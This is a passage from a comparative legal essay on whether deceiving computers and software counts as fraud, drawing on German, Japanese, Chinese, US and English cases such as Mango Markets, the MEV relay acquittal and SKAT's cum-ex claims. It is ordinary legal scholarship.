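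The BGH instead imagined a counter clerk who checks only what the computer checks. The computer checked whether the withdrawal was within the customer's limit, not whether she was likely to repay, so she had not used the data without authorisation. The court found support in section 266b, introduced by the same Act, which sets a lower maximum sentence for cardholders who misuse their own cards. Convicting them of computer fraud would have made that leniency pointless. The BGH conceded that many people who overdraw at their own bank's machines would go unpunished, but said that filling such a gap was the legislature's job. This defendant had still committed ordinary fraud against the bank staff who opened her accounts.

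On 3 December 2025 the BGH applied the test to contactless payment, in case 5 StR 362/25. A man had taken a bank card from its owner by force. At a nearby kiosk, he bought nine packs of cigarettes from a machine for 109 euros, tapping the card separately for each pack and never entering a PIN. He also used the card to buy goods for 10.90 euros and pay off a debt of 20 euros. The regional court in Kiel convicted him of robbery and, for the payments, of computer fraud against the bank that issued the card.

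The BGH quashed the computer fraud conviction. When a customer pays without a PIN, the bank's system checks only that the card hasn't been blocked and that the payment is within the spending limit. The bank has deliberately given up the stronger identity check that payment law otherwise requires and accepted the resulting risk of misuse. The court concluded that the bank therefore could not claim that the card user's identity was decisive for it. A customer who presented the card to a hypothetical clerk who made only these checks would not be implying that they were entitled to use it, so there was no equivalent of a lie.

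The robber had not defrauded the kiosk owner either. Once the bank approves such a payment, it owes the shop the money no matter who held the card. The shop is as well placed as if it had received cash, so it has no reason to think about the cardholder's identity. The German court's account of what a shopkeeper thinks is more believable than that of the House of Lords, which had found deception on similar facts in *Charles* and *Lambie*.

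The robbery conviction stood, but the BGH ordered a new trial on the payments. It said the offence of unlawfully suppressing or altering data might still apply, because the robber had cut the owner off from the data on the card. The trial court had made no findings about whether he intended this.

### False data that nobody checks

In November 2013, the BGH ruled that the law protects an owner against people who enter false data, even if the owner checks nothing.

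The case concerned a quick procedure for collecting debts, in which a creditor applies to a court for an order to pay and can then enforce the debt without a hearing if the debtor does not object. In 2007 a woman applied for an order against a firm for 180,960 euros, citing a contract that did not exist. The court sent the papers to her mother, a partner in the firm, who, as agreed with her daughter, did not object or tell the other partner. The daughter then had 184,324.60 euros seized from the firm's bank account.

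A computer had processed the application. According to Heghmanns, such a system checks that the form is complete, rejects impossible dates such as 34 March, and passes unusually large claims to a human official. It does not check whether the debt exists. The BGH nevertheless held that the woman had committed computer fraud by using incorrect data. A human official would not have investigated the debt either, but would have had to refuse the order if they learned that the claim was invented. The rules of civil procedure also oblige applicants to tell the truth, so an official who issued the order would have done so believing that the applicant had told the truth.

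Heghmanns agrees with the result but finds this belief implausible, because nobody who works in a court and sees its daily disputes assumes that claimants tell the truth. Heghmanns argues that the official assumes only that the court is not helping someone enforce a claim they know to be false, and that this is enough for an error.

The two decisions are compatible because only the woman's data contained a false statement. She had expressly asserted a debt, in a procedure where the law required her to be truthful. The robber's card data were correct, so to find a lie, the court had to read an implied statement into the tap of the card. It looked for one by considering what the bank cared about.

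It can be difficult to tell whether input asserts anything. In January 2013 a BGH panel decided a case about mass direct debits, where the person submitting them enters a digit to select the type of debit. The panel took the view that entering the digit usually states that the account holder has agreed to that type. In 2015 another panel left open whether to follow this view, because the digit might be only a control code. The same distinction, between a false statement and a planted instruction, applies to AI agents, which are much more complex systems.

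### Objections to the clerk

A court in Nuremberg has tested how far the 2013 reasoning extends. A doctor who worked in Bavarian vaccination centres during the Covid-19 pandemic had allegedly billed 641,467.47 euros incorrectly, including for shifts that never took place. The billing software checked that the doctor was on the medical register and added up the fees, but neither the software nor the staff checked whether anybody had done the work. The billing body did not consider this check its job.

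In its order *Computerbetrug bei Nichtprüfen von Daten durch das Programm* (2024), LG Nürnberg-Fürth said that there was probably no offence by the usual standard. Deception works on what somebody thinks, and here nobody thought anything about the shifts. To say that the software assumed honesty would be a "counterfactual fiction". The court still sent the case to trial because it considered this consistent with the 2013 decision. The doctor had to tick a box confirming that a bill was true before submitting it, and an imaginary employee would have relied on the tick. An employee who happened to notice a false bill would also have had to stop the payment.

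The judges were right about the fiction, which is not confined to billing software. A clerk who checks only what the computer checks cannot tell a thief with a stolen card and the right PIN from the owner. Yet the courts treat that thief's withdrawal as the standard case of computer fraud. The best explanation is that a bank shows it cares who is holding the card by demanding a PIN, and that waiving the PIN for small sums shows it does not care enough at those amounts. If so, the clerk's beliefs matter little. The court is asking what the owner wanted, but accepts as evidence only what the owner built into the system. That brings the test closer to the owner's-will reading than the BGH admits.

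The clerk is also assumed to notice only what the machine can. In the 1991 case, the forged cards were blanks that looked nothing like the originals, and any human teller would have refused them. The BGH thought this irrelevant as long as a cash machine has no "sense organs" to notice the difference. It follows that the clerk should notice more as machines do, which would matter for an agent that reads whole web pages.

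A practical objection is that the test makes the criminal law's protection depend on how carefully the victim checks. Section 263a does not protect a bank that drops the PIN to speed up small payments if a thief exploits the missing check. That seems tolerable for a large bank, which chose the risk and can limit it or reverse its choice. It is harder to justify for people who use a system that someone else designed. An English judge applied similar reasoning in a civil case in 2025, rejecting the Danish tax authority's claim over refunds it had paid with almost no checks.

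Finally, the wording of section 263a does not mention a clerk. The BGH acknowledged in 2016 that the test narrows the text and that the scholar Achenbach had criticised it. Austria's version, which does not use the word "unauthorised", shows that a legislature can write the offence without raising the question of a clerk. According to JUSLINE's *§ 148a StGB Betrügerischer Datenverarbeitungsmißbrauch*, the Austrian offence covers anyone who, intending an unlawful gain, causes a loss by influencing the result of automated processing through the program, the data or the course of the process. The basic maximum sentence is only six months.

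Glaser (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Strafrecht*, considers how this offence could apply when the victim uses AI. Austrian fraud requires the offender to deceive "somebody", and Glaser argues that courts may not interpret that word to include an AI system, because criminal law forbids extending an offence by analogy. Extortion has the same limit. In Glaser's example, a blackmailer threatens to poison a food company's products, and the AI that manages the company weighs the risks and pays. This is not extortion, because no person has been coerced, but the blackmailer has influenced the result of data processing. Glaser thinks the wording of the data-processing offence allows courts to punish this, and expects the offence, which courts have rarely applied, to become more important.

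### Japan and the treaties

Japan added its computer fraud offence, article 246-2 of the Penal Code, in 1987. Ordinary fraud under article 246 requires the offender to deceive a person. Japanese courts already treated a withdrawal from a cash machine with a stolen card as theft of the banknotes, so the gap concerned intangible gains, such as a credit to an account.

The new article covers someone who gives "false information or wrongful commands" to a computer that another person uses for business, and thereby creates a false electronic record of the acquisition, loss or alteration of property rights. It also covers someone who uses such a record in another's business. In both cases the offender must obtain an unlawful gain for themselves or someone else. The maximum sentence is ten years.

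Japan's Supreme Court interpreted "false information" broadly in 2006. The defendant had entered the name, number and expiry date from a stolen credit card on a payment website, and received electronic money worth about 113,000 yen. Although the card details were all correct, the court held that the defendant had given false information by implying that the cardholder was making the purchase. The BGH would look for the same implied statement, but would first consider whether it mattered to the recipient.

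Section 2(5) of the English Fraud Act has no counterpart to the Japanese phrase "wrongful commands". Commentators generally take the phrase to mean commands that nobody should give the system, considering the purpose for which its owner runs it. A Japanese prosecutor can therefore rely on the command itself, without recasting it as a statement of fact, which helps when the input is a planted instruction. But the prosecutor must still prove that the command produced a false record of property rights, and a command that makes a computer deliver goods or reveal a secret might not do so.

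The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, an international treaty that opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, is broader. Article 8 requires states to punish anyone who intentionally and "without right" causes another person to lose property by entering, altering, deleting or suppressing computer data, or by interfering with the functioning of a computer system. The offender must also have a fraudulent or dishonest intent to obtain an economic benefit without right. The article does not require a false statement, a false record or a deceived person.

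Much depends on the words "without right", which the treaty leaves each country's law to define. The Council of Europe's *Status regarding Budapest Convention* lists section 263a as Germany's computer fraud offence, although German courts read it to exclude the robber who bought cigarettes. A state can thus adopt the treaty's broad wording while its courts still ask whether a human clerk would have been deceived.

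The United Nations adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024 and opened it for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Article 13 repeats the two methods in the Budapest text with small changes and adds a third, deceiving a person about facts through a computer system so that the person does something they would not otherwise have done. The drafters evidently had online scams in mind. They listed deceiving people and manipulating data as separate ways to commit one offence, so they did not have to decide whether a machine can be deceived. They also avoided choosing between theft and fraud by naming both in the article's title.

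### China: theft or fraud?

China did not create a separate offence of computer fraud. Article 287 of its Criminal Law applies the ordinary offences to people who use computers to commit theft, fraud and similar crimes. Chinese lawyers therefore have to decide which offence fits, so whether a machine can be deceived matters more there than in Germany or Japan. The answer can affect whether there is a crime at all, because official guidelines from 2011 and 2013 set the threshold for ordinary fraud at 3,000 to 10,000 yuan, depending on the province, and the threshold for ordinary theft at 1,000 to 3,000.

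The best-known case involved Xu Ting, a young migrant worker in Guangzhou. In April 2006 he asked a faulty cash machine for 1,000 yuan and found that it had deducted only 1 yuan from his account, which held less than 200. He repeated the withdrawal until he had taken about 175,000 yuan. A court convicted him of theft from a financial institution and sentenced him to life imprisonment. After a public outcry the appeal court ordered a retrial, and in March 2008 the trial court again convicted him of theft but reduced the sentence to five years. Because this was below the statutory minimum, the Supreme People's Court had to approve it.

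Xu used his own card and the correct PIN, so it is hard to say what lie he told. An Australian court would probably have started from the terms of his account, as in *Moore*. But Moore's bank recorded each withdrawal as a debt, while Xu's bank recorded almost nothing.

Only weeks later, China's highest prosecution office, by contrast, classified finding a lost bank card and using it in a cash machine as credit card fraud. Its 2008 reply to prosecutors in Zhejiang province relied on the part of article 196 that covers impersonating the cardholder. Since the finder deals only with a machine, the reply seems to assume that a machine can be deceived. The same article, however, classifies the use of a *stolen* card as theft, so the law treats two people who do the same thing at the cash machine differently according to how they got the card.

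Zhang Mingkai, a criminal law professor at Tsinghua University, rejects the reply's assumption, arguing that only a human being can make the mistake that fraud requires. Because credit card fraud is a type of fraud, Zhang argues, impersonating the cardholder should count only when the offender deceives a human being. A finder who uses the card at a cash machine takes the bank's money without the bank's consent, which is theft. Zhang also warns that if machines could be deceived, the boundary between the two offences would disappear, since even putting a metal disc into a vending machine would become fraud. By the same logic, a burglar who opened an electronic lock with a copied code would be committing fraud. Zhang adds that the German and Japanese legislatures would hardly have needed to create new offences if the old ones had covered machines.

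Liu Xianquan, of the East China University of Political Science and Law, disagrees. Liu argues that programmers have given cash machines some of a bank clerk's ability to recognise customers, which makes a cash machine neither a simple machine nor a person. When it uses that ability, it acts on the bank's behalf. In Liu's view, exploiting a mistake in recognition is therefore fraud, while exploiting a mechanical fault is theft. This distinction fits both the finder of the card, whom the machine mistakes for the card's owner, and Xu Ting, whose machine had broken down.

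Liu has extended the argument to AI. As software takes over identifying people and judging their requests, Liu sees less reason to treat lying to it differently from lying to the employee it replaced. Zhang's supporters can answer that even a sophisticated recognition system only applies rules its operator chose, and that the operator is not mistaken about anything when it does so.

Liu's theory explains the cash machine cases neatly, but its distinction is hard to apply to an AI agent. A cash machine has one part that reads cards and another that counts notes, so it is usually clear which failed. A language model uses the same process to read a page, recognise a seller and decide to pay. Zhang's position avoids this difficulty, but it relies on the law of theft to cover what fraud does not. That works better in China than in Germany, because many Chinese courts and scholars accept that a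 person can steal a bank balance.

The dispute extends to cases where humans are present. In 2017 a court in Shishi, in Fujian province, tried a man who had pasted his own payment codes over those of several shops. Customers scanned the codes and paid him about 7,000 yuan instead of paying the shopkeepers. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, but the court convicted him of theft, comparing a shop's payment code to its till. The customers were mistaken about whose code it was, but they received their goods and lost nothing, while the shopkeepers lost the money without deciding to give it to him.

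Zhang denies that a machine can be deceived but still classifies the swapped codes as fraud. In Zhang's analysis, the customers are people acting on a mistake, and they pay out their own money in a way that causes the shop a loss. Fraud of this kind involves three parties, and the person deceived need not be the one who suffers the loss.

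## When is lying to software fraud in the United States?

Wire fraud, the main fraud offence that American federal prosecutors use, punishes the scheme itself, so they can prove it without showing that anyone believed the lie. They therefore seldom have to argue about whether a machine can believe one.

The states had earlier dealt with vending machines by creating specific offences. New York's Penal Law, for example, makes it a crime to put a slug, an object that fits the machine and serves as an improper substitute for a coin, bill or token, into a coin machine with intent to defraud the machine's owner. Because the intent must be to defraud the owner, a court does not have to consider whether the machine was deceived. But slug laws cover only physical objects, so they don't apply to someone who sends false data to a computer.

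### What prosecutors must prove

The wire fraud statute, section 1343 of title 18 of the United States Code, covers "any scheme or artifice to defraud" and schemes to get money or property by "false or fraudulent pretenses, representations, or promises". The defendant must intend to defraud, and someone must send an electronic communication between states or countries to further the scheme, as happens in most internet frauds. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years.

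The falsehood must also be material. The statute does not contain that word, but the Supreme Court read the requirement into it in *Neder v. United States* (1999). A false statement is material if it tends naturally to influence the decision of whoever receives it, or is capable of doing so. The Court also said that prosecutors do not have to prove reliance or loss, although a person suing for deceit normally must. A thief who emails false invoices to a thousand companies therefore commits wire fraud even if every company deletes the message.

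Finally, the scheme must aim to obtain money or property. In *Ciminelli* (2023), the Supreme Court held that depriving someone of information they need to make an economic decision is not enough. In 2025, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, applied this limit to the case of Nathaniel Chastain, a former employee of an online marketplace for digital collectibles. He had traded on his advance knowledge of which items the marketplace would feature. According to Steptoe's *Second Circuit Vacates Conviction in Crypto Insider Trading Case*, the majority held that prosecutors had to prove that this information had commercial value, while Judge Cabranes argued in dissent that precedent required no such proof. The dispute could matter a great deal when an attacker lies to a machine to get data rather than money.

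Section 1343 has no deeming clause like section 2(5) of the English Fraud Act, but prosecutors have still used it against people who dealt only with software. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) point out in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* that this use of the statute worries security researchers, who often feed false data to the systems they test.

Whether the recipient is a person or a program still affects whether a statement is false and whether it is material. A command to a program may not assert anything, so it is hard to call false. A program may also ignore the false part of its input, in which case the falsehood is hard to call material. Trial judges in New York acquitted one defendant of wire fraud for lack of falsity in 2025 and two more for lack of materiality in 2026.

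### Mango Markets and the meaning of "borrow"

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million in cryptocurrency from Mango Markets, a trading platform that ran automatically. Customers could borrow against assets they deposited, and the program set each customer's credit limit from current market prices.

Eisenberg used two accounts to take opposite sides of a bet on the price of MNGO, the platform's own token. He then bought MNGO on other exchanges until its price had risen more than tenfold. This gave one of his accounts a large paper profit, which the program let him borrow against. He withdrew the borrowed money, the price collapsed, and the remaining collateral was worth far less than the debt. He returned about $67 million after negotiating with the holders of the platform's tokens.

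Eisenberg publicly called all this "legal open market actions, using the protocol as designed", but in April 2024 a jury convicted him of wire fraud, commodities fraud and market manipulation.

On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian set aside the whole verdict. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had not shown enough connection between those offences and New York, where they had brought the case. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found too little evidence that Eisenberg had made any false statement to Mango Markets.

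Prosecutors had argued that Eisenberg falsely implied that he would repay what he "borrowed" and that his collateral had the value the program assigned it. But the platform had no terms of service, no rule against manipulating prices and no stated duty to repay. The price the program used was also the real market price at that moment, even though Eisenberg had pushed it up.

The judge's answer on the price is persuasive, because Eisenberg gave the program no false figure. The answer on repayment is more doubtful. A person who borrows from a bank while planning to keep the money lies about their intentions, and most people would expect "borrow" to mean the same on a website. The judge gave more weight to how the platform worked than to the word's ordinary meaning.

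The ruling does not permit market manipulation. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that the judge used the platform's design to determine what its users could expect of one another, but did not apply this reasoning to Eisenberg's purchases on other exchanges. The judge assessed those purchases by their effect on the wider market.

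Prosecutors have appealed the wire fraud acquittal, arguing that the judge "ignored critical evidence", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Because a jury had already convicted Eisenberg, the court could restore that verdict without a new trial.

### The relay that did not check

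The other New York case concerned Ethereum, a public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions. About every 12 seconds, the network selects a computer called a validator to add the next block of transactions. Anyone can see many of the waiting transactions, and some traders run "sandwich bots" to profit from this. When a bot detects that somebody is about to buy a token, it buys the token first, waits for the other purchase to push up the price, and then sells.

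A validator that could read a bot's plans in advance could exploit them in turn. Software called MEV-Boost is meant to prevent this. MEV stands for maximal extractable value, the profit someone can make by choosing the order of transactions. With MEV-Boost, specialist builders assemble the blocks and pass them to an intermediary called a relay. The validator must sign a summary of the block, called the header, before the relay reveals the transactions.

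In April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, both MIT graduates, found a way around this protection. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes how they lured the bots with eight bait transactions. Their validator then signed a header with only zeros in two important fields. The relay did not check those fields and handed over the block's contents. The brothers swapped in their own transactions, and prosecutors alleged that they took about $25 million from the bots' operators in roughly 12 seconds.

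Judge Jessica Clarke refused to dismiss the charges in July 2025, and the case went to trial that autumn. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reported that the jurors could not agree after three weeks of evidence and three days of deliberation. Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November.

Prosecutors wanted to retry the brothers, but on 16 November 2026 Judge Clarke acquitted them of wire fraud and of conspiring to commit it, because the false header fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". Clarke also acquitted them of conspiracy to launder money, since that charge depended on the proceeds of the alleged fraud.

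Under *Neder*, prosecutors need not prove reliance, so Chowdhary's summary of the reasoning, that a lie nobody relies on cannot be material, would be wrong as a general rule. The ruling makes better sense if the zeros could not have influenced this relay at all, since its code never checked them.

Even so, the ruling leaves a difficulty, because software has no general standard of conduct for courts to apply. When the recipient is a person, courts generally consider what would matter to people making that kind of decision, so a borrower who invents an income can't escape conviction just because one loan officer never reads the forms. With software, a judge has to choose between the code as it ran and the code as its designers meant it to run. Clarke's finding follows the code that ran, which ignored the zeros. A relay that checked the fields would presumably have rejected the header. A prosecutor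 could reply that a missing check is like a careless loan officer and shouldn't excuse the liar either.

The German Federal Court of Justice took a view closer to the prosecutor's in its 2013 ruling on the invented debt. But in that case the rules of civil procedure required the applicant to tell the truth, whereas Clarke described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

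The acquittal almost certainly ends the prosecution. In *Martin Linen* (1977), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits defendants after a jury deadlocks, because a successful appeal would lead to a second trial for the same offence. Clarke did not decide whether the brothers had committed a crime that prosecutors had not charged. Other judges also do not have to follow a trial judge's reasoning.

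### Ten thousand listeners who did not exist

Michael Smith, from North Carolina, also lied mainly to software, but he is going to prison. Streaming services pay royalties according to how often people play each song. Smith used AI to generate hundreds of thousands of songs, then had automated accounts play them billions of times. He ran up to 10,000 accounts at a time (Compton, 2026, *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*).

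Smith estimated that his bots could play about 661,440 songs a day and earn more than $1.2 million a year, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud*. That is about half a cent per play. He collected more than $8 million in total, much of which would otherwise have gone to other musicians because the money for royalties is limited.

Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and on 6 October Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that prosecutors had wanted closer to four years.

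The services pay for human listening, so each play by a bot implied that somebody had chosen to hear the song. That implied statement was material because the services look for artificial plays and withhold royalties on the ones they find. Prosecutors alleged that Smith spread the plays across many songs to avoid detection, opened accounts under false names and accepted terms that prohibited artificial streaming.

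Smith pleaded guilty, so no jury decided whether these facts amounted to fraud. Dynamis LLP's *Is Using AI and Bots to Boost Streams a Crime?*, by a former federal prosecutor, lists arguments that other defendants could still raise. One is that a platform cannot easily claim that bots deceived it if it knows they are present and benefits from the inflated activity. That argument would have been weak for Smith, who hid his bots from the platforms. Another is that a breach of a platform's terms belongs in a civil court. A Danish court rejected that argument in 2024, when it convicted someone of fraud for profiting from artificial streams.

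### "Code is law"

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig popularized the phrase "code is law", arguing in 1999 that the design of software constrains people much as law does. Some cryptocurrency traders use it to make the stronger claim that people who use a program have agreed to whatever it allows. News coverage such as Toon's *Code is Law* (2026) applied the slogan to the Peraire-Bueno acquittal.

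Defence lawyers argue more narrowly that a person who exploits a design flaw may be greedy or unfair but has not lied. DL News reported that at a hearing in 2026, a lawyer for James Peraire-Bueno compared him to Eisenberg, saying both had made millions from a design flaw and both deserved an acquittal.

Prosecutors answer that a program's ability to do something does not show that anyone permitted it. They accused the brothers of having "tampered with" the process that validates Ethereum transactions. The High Court of Australia reasoned similarly about the offline cash machine in *Kennison*. Dynamis adds that fraud law has never depended on technology, and that a person who knowingly falsifies the signals a system uses to allocate money commits ordinary fraud by modern means.

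The defence can reply that the bank in *Kennison* had rules about who was entitled to money, and the court could compare the machine's behaviour with those rules. If a platform publishes no rules except its code, a judge has no such standard and no basis for inferring that a user's command implied a promise. Fair notice is also a problem, because people should be able to find out that something is a crime before they do it.

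The slogan may also help a defendant as evidence of what they believed. Prosecutors argued at the Peraire-Bueno trial that the brothers could be guilty "even if they didn't know" that their actions were illegal, which led to a courtroom clash (DL News). Ignorance of the law is generally no defence, but wire fraud requires an intent to defraud. A trader who sincerely thinks that everyone on a platform has accepted such tactics may not intend to deceive anybody. That belief would be harder to credit in someone who, like Smith, worked to hide what they were doing.

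Rules written outside the code can change whether lying to software is fraud, as a case about baseball betting suggests. Prosecutors allege that two pitchers for the Cleveland Guardians, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, agreed to throw particular pitches so that gamblers could bet on them. The gamblers won at least $450,000 from betting platforms that operated online and in person. The defendants argued that the gamblers could not have misstated anything because the platforms gave them no chance to make a statement when they placed a bet.

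In September, District Judge Matsumoto refused to dismiss the wire fraud conspiracy charge (*Memorandum and Order*, 2026). The judge held that prosecutors need only prove a scheme to deceive, and that the alleged scheme falsely presented the bets as made without secret information. Conduct can imply such a claim, the judge explained, just as submitting a rigged bid for a contract implies that the bidder is genuinely competing. The gamblers had to accept the platforms' terms of use, which prohibited betting on confidential information.

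The judge ruled before trial and so had to assume that the allegations were true. The judge also wrote that the charge does not require a material misstatement, which is hard to reconcile with *Neder* unless the judge meant only that the deception need not be in words. But it makes sense to treat these bets differently from Eisenberg's loan. The gamblers and Eisenberg all sent commands that a system accepted, but the gamblers had agreed to rules that gave their commands an implied meaning, and Mango Markets had no comparable rules.

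The cases suggest that using a system's rules as written is not wire fraud, even when its designers never wanted the result. It becomes fraud when the user states or implies something untrue that could influence whether the system pays. Written terms make it easier for a court to find that the user implied something, but they can't be essential, because a false name or a forged invoice is a lie on any platform. Relying too heavily on written terms would also let companies turn breaches of those terms into federal crimes. Courts have faced a similar risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law.

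The "code is law" defence is strongest against the operators of sandwich bots, who chose an environment without terms of use and made their living by exploiting other people's trades. It is much weaker against a household that asks a shopping agent to buy an oven, because the household has not agreed that the owner of any web page may keep whatever they can get the agent to pay. A false notice about the seller's bank account is an express statement in ordinary language, and unlike the zeros in the header, it changes where the money goes. If the attacker planted an instruction instead, prosecutors would still have the problem they had in *Eisenberg* of showing that a command implied something false.

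## When can the owner of a deceived system sue for deceit?

In English law, someone who loses money because of another person's lie can claim compensation under the tort (civil wrong) of deceit. The claimant has to show that the lie worked, unlike a prosecutor in an American wire fraud case.

The usual definition of deceit comes from *Derry v Peek* (1889), which SCL's *Lying to the Computer* (2007) summarises. The defendant must have made a false statement of fact, either knowing it was false or not caring whether it was true, and must have intended the claimant to act on it. The claimant must then have acted on it and suffered a loss.

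Courts test reliance by considering whether the claimant would have done the same thing if the defendant had made no statement at all. The lie does not have to be the claimant's only reason for acting. If it was likely to persuade someone to act as the claimant did, the court will normally infer that it persuaded the claimant, and a proven fraudster will find that inference very hard to rebut. The Commercial Court set out these rules in *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025).

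Judges disagree about whether the claimant must have had the statement consciously in mind. In *Leeds City Council v Barclays Bank* (2021), the council argued that the bank had implied it was not manipulating interest rates. The judge held that the council could not have relied on this, because the possibility of manipulation had never occurred to it. In the same year, another judge let a claim by car buyers go ahead, although they had presumably never imagined that anything was wrong with their cars' emissions tests. If the stricter view is right and applies to software, nobody could rely through a machine on a statement that was only implied.

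Mr Justice Andrew Baker, who decided the *Solo Capital* case, thought that the disagreement might not be real. He gave the example of the diner in *DPP v Ray*, whose order implied that he intended to pay. A court can ask what the waiter would have done if the diner had said, while ordering, that he did not intend to pay. If the waiter would have refused to serve him, the implied statement had an effect, even if the waiter never thought about it. A court could ask the same question about a computer.

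### Renault's discount code

In *Renault v Fleetpro* (2007), the High Court first had to decide whether a claimant can rely on a lie through a computer. Renault UK offered discounts on new cars to members of the British Airline Pilots Association (BALPA) and their immediate families, and Fleetpro took the orders. Over ten months Fleetpro placed 217 orders, of which only three were for eligible buyers, according to Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court*. Fleetpro's sole director, Russell Thoms, had been passing the discount to internet brokers, who resold the cars to the public. Renault UK claimed almost £700,000, or roughly £3,300 for each ineligible car.

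Thoms emailed each order to a Renault sales executive and included the code "BALPA" or the number 46172, which marked it as coming from a qualifying customer. The executive printed the email and an assistant typed it into Renault's computer, after which everything was automatic. The judge, Richard Seymour QC, called the assistant "the last human brain in contact with the claim" that the order qualified.

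Seymour saw no objection in principle to holding that a person can make a fraudulent misrepresentation to a machine acting for the claimant, provided the machine is "set up to process certain information in a particular way" and would have processed the transaction differently if given the correct information. Renault's computer met this condition because the code produced the discount and an honest order would not have contained the code.

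Fleetpro also argued that Renault UK's employees had caused the loss by processing the orders. Seymour found that two employees had either understood what was going on or shut their eyes to something "blindingly obvious". A similar scheme for Microsoft staff had produced five sales in three years. But he followed a 1914 ruling that a liar has no defence merely because the victim's agent knew the truth. The same rule might help the owner of an AI agent. If a shopping agent had the seller's correct account number on file and paid the thief anyway, the thief could hardly escape liability on the ground that the agent had the right number.

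Renault UK still recovered nothing. It had made a profit on every car, and most if not all of them were built to order, so without the false orders it would not have made that profit. In *Deceit*, a message to an academic mailing list, Tettenborn (2007) explains that Renault UK had not proved that these buyers would otherwise have paid the standard price. The judge also held that he had no power to make Fleetpro hand over its own profits. In a reply on the same list, also titled *Deceit*, Mitchell (2007) doubts that the earlier judicial remark behind that conclusion deserved much weight, and sees no obvious reason to deny victims of deceit such a remedy.

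SCL called the result rather harsh because Renault UK had lost part of its usual profit. But the result follows from the purpose of damages, which is to put the claimant where it would have been without the lie. A household whose agent has sent $5,000 to a thief can easily show a loss. A shop whose sales agent has been deceived into giving student discounts may be unable to show one, like Renault UK, unless it can prove that at least some of the customers would have paid full price.

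Renault UK lost for lack of damage, so the result did not strictly depend on what Seymour said about machines. But *Clerk & Lindsell on Torts*, a leading textbook, cites the case for the rule that reliance by a machine under the claimant's control is enough, and Baker agreed with the principle in 2025.

### 4,170 claims for tax that nobody had paid

The *Solo Capital* case was about Danish tax refunds. Danish companies had to withhold 27% of each dividend as tax, but some foreign investors, such as American pension funds, were exempt under tax treaties and could apply for a refund. Between 2012 and 2015 the Danish tax authority, known as SKAT, paid 4,170 refund claims connected with a group of London traders, the best known of whom is Sanjay Shah. The claims totalled just under DKK 12.1 billion (about £1.4 billion) and averaged about £335,000 each.

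The traders used "cum-ex" deals, in which the parties agree to buy and sell shares on or before the day a company declares a dividend but complete the deal after the date that determines who receives it. In Shah's version, the parties settled their trades against each other in a loop, and none of them ever had shares. The supposed buyer's custodian, the firm that held its account, gave it a credit in place of a dividend. The custodian also issued a credit advice, a slip recording the payment and a figure for tax, which an agent sent to SKAT with a refund form. Baker found that none of the 4,170 refund claims was valid under Danish tax law.

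Sven Nielsen processed almost all of the claims. He had learned the job from his manager in the mid-1980s and by 2015 was handling 70 to 80 claims a day. He checked that the applicant had used the right form, that the figures were consistent, that there was a credit advice, and that the payee had the right tax status abroad. If so, he entered the claim in SKAT's data system and SKAT paid it. It was not his job to consider whether the applicant had owned shares or whether anyone had withheld tax, and he did not know enough to do so.

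SKAT sued in London for deceit and brought other claims that depended on the same alleged falsehoods. It said the papers falsely stated that the applicants had owned shares, received dividends and had tax withheld from them, and that the custodians honestly believed this.

SKAT lost on two grounds. Baker held first that most of these statements had never been made. Applicants used the form to claim a refund, but did not have to certify that they were entitled to one, and in his view "I claim a refund" does not mean "I state that the legal requirements for a refund are met". The credit advices recorded what a custodian had paid its client, which might not have come from a real dividend. The one possible exception was the statement that tax had been withheld, which would have been false. Three of the four agents who filed the claims may have made that statement in their cover letters, which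 accompanied 2,938 of the claims.

The other ground was that nothing in the papers had misled SKAT into paying. Nielsen ignored the cover letters, and Baker found that he would have processed the claims the same way if the letters had contained only a greeting.

### Systemic reliance

That could have ended the case. But SKAT also argued that, even if Nielsen gave no thought to what the papers said, the people who designed his job might have, and that SKAT might have relied on the statements through the system those people set up.

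Baker accepted that this is possible in law and called it "systemic reliance". In his example, ticking a box on an online application amounts to a statement of fact, and the software rejects any application without the tick. If the designers required the tick because of the statement it conveys, they have relied on that statement in advance, and the reliance is complete each time the software accepts an application. Baker added that the same applies if a clerk checks for the tick instead of a computer. The clerk need not read the words beside the box, and may even misunderstand them, because only the designers' reason for requiring the tick matters.

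The argument therefore depended on why SKAT's process was designed as it was, but SKAT called no witness who had designed it. It asked the court to infer that the process must have been built to obtain the statements a valid claim would need. Baker thought an authority of its size must have had senior people who could have explained its decisions, and he counted their absence against SKAT.

The evidence he did have pointed the other way. In 2006 a French company claimed DKK 405 million, more than half the tax on one company's dividend. SKAT officials realised that their standard paperwork did not show who had traded what, and asked for more documents before paying. But SKAT then introduced a simpler form, which no longer required the Danish company to certify that it had deducted tax. In 2012 an official wrote of unjustified refunds, "I dare not quantify our losses". A draft internal report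 in 2015 recommended making applicants declare that they had been shareholders, which would have been unnecessary if the form already required this.

The size of the refunds was also hard to explain if SKAT was relying on the statements about shares in the papers. For Carlsberg's 2015 dividend, the refunds in this case alone equalled 75% of all the tax due. Baker concluded that SKAT knew it was not receiving the kind of statements it alleged, but paid the refunds anyway.

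### Does a careless victim lose the claim?

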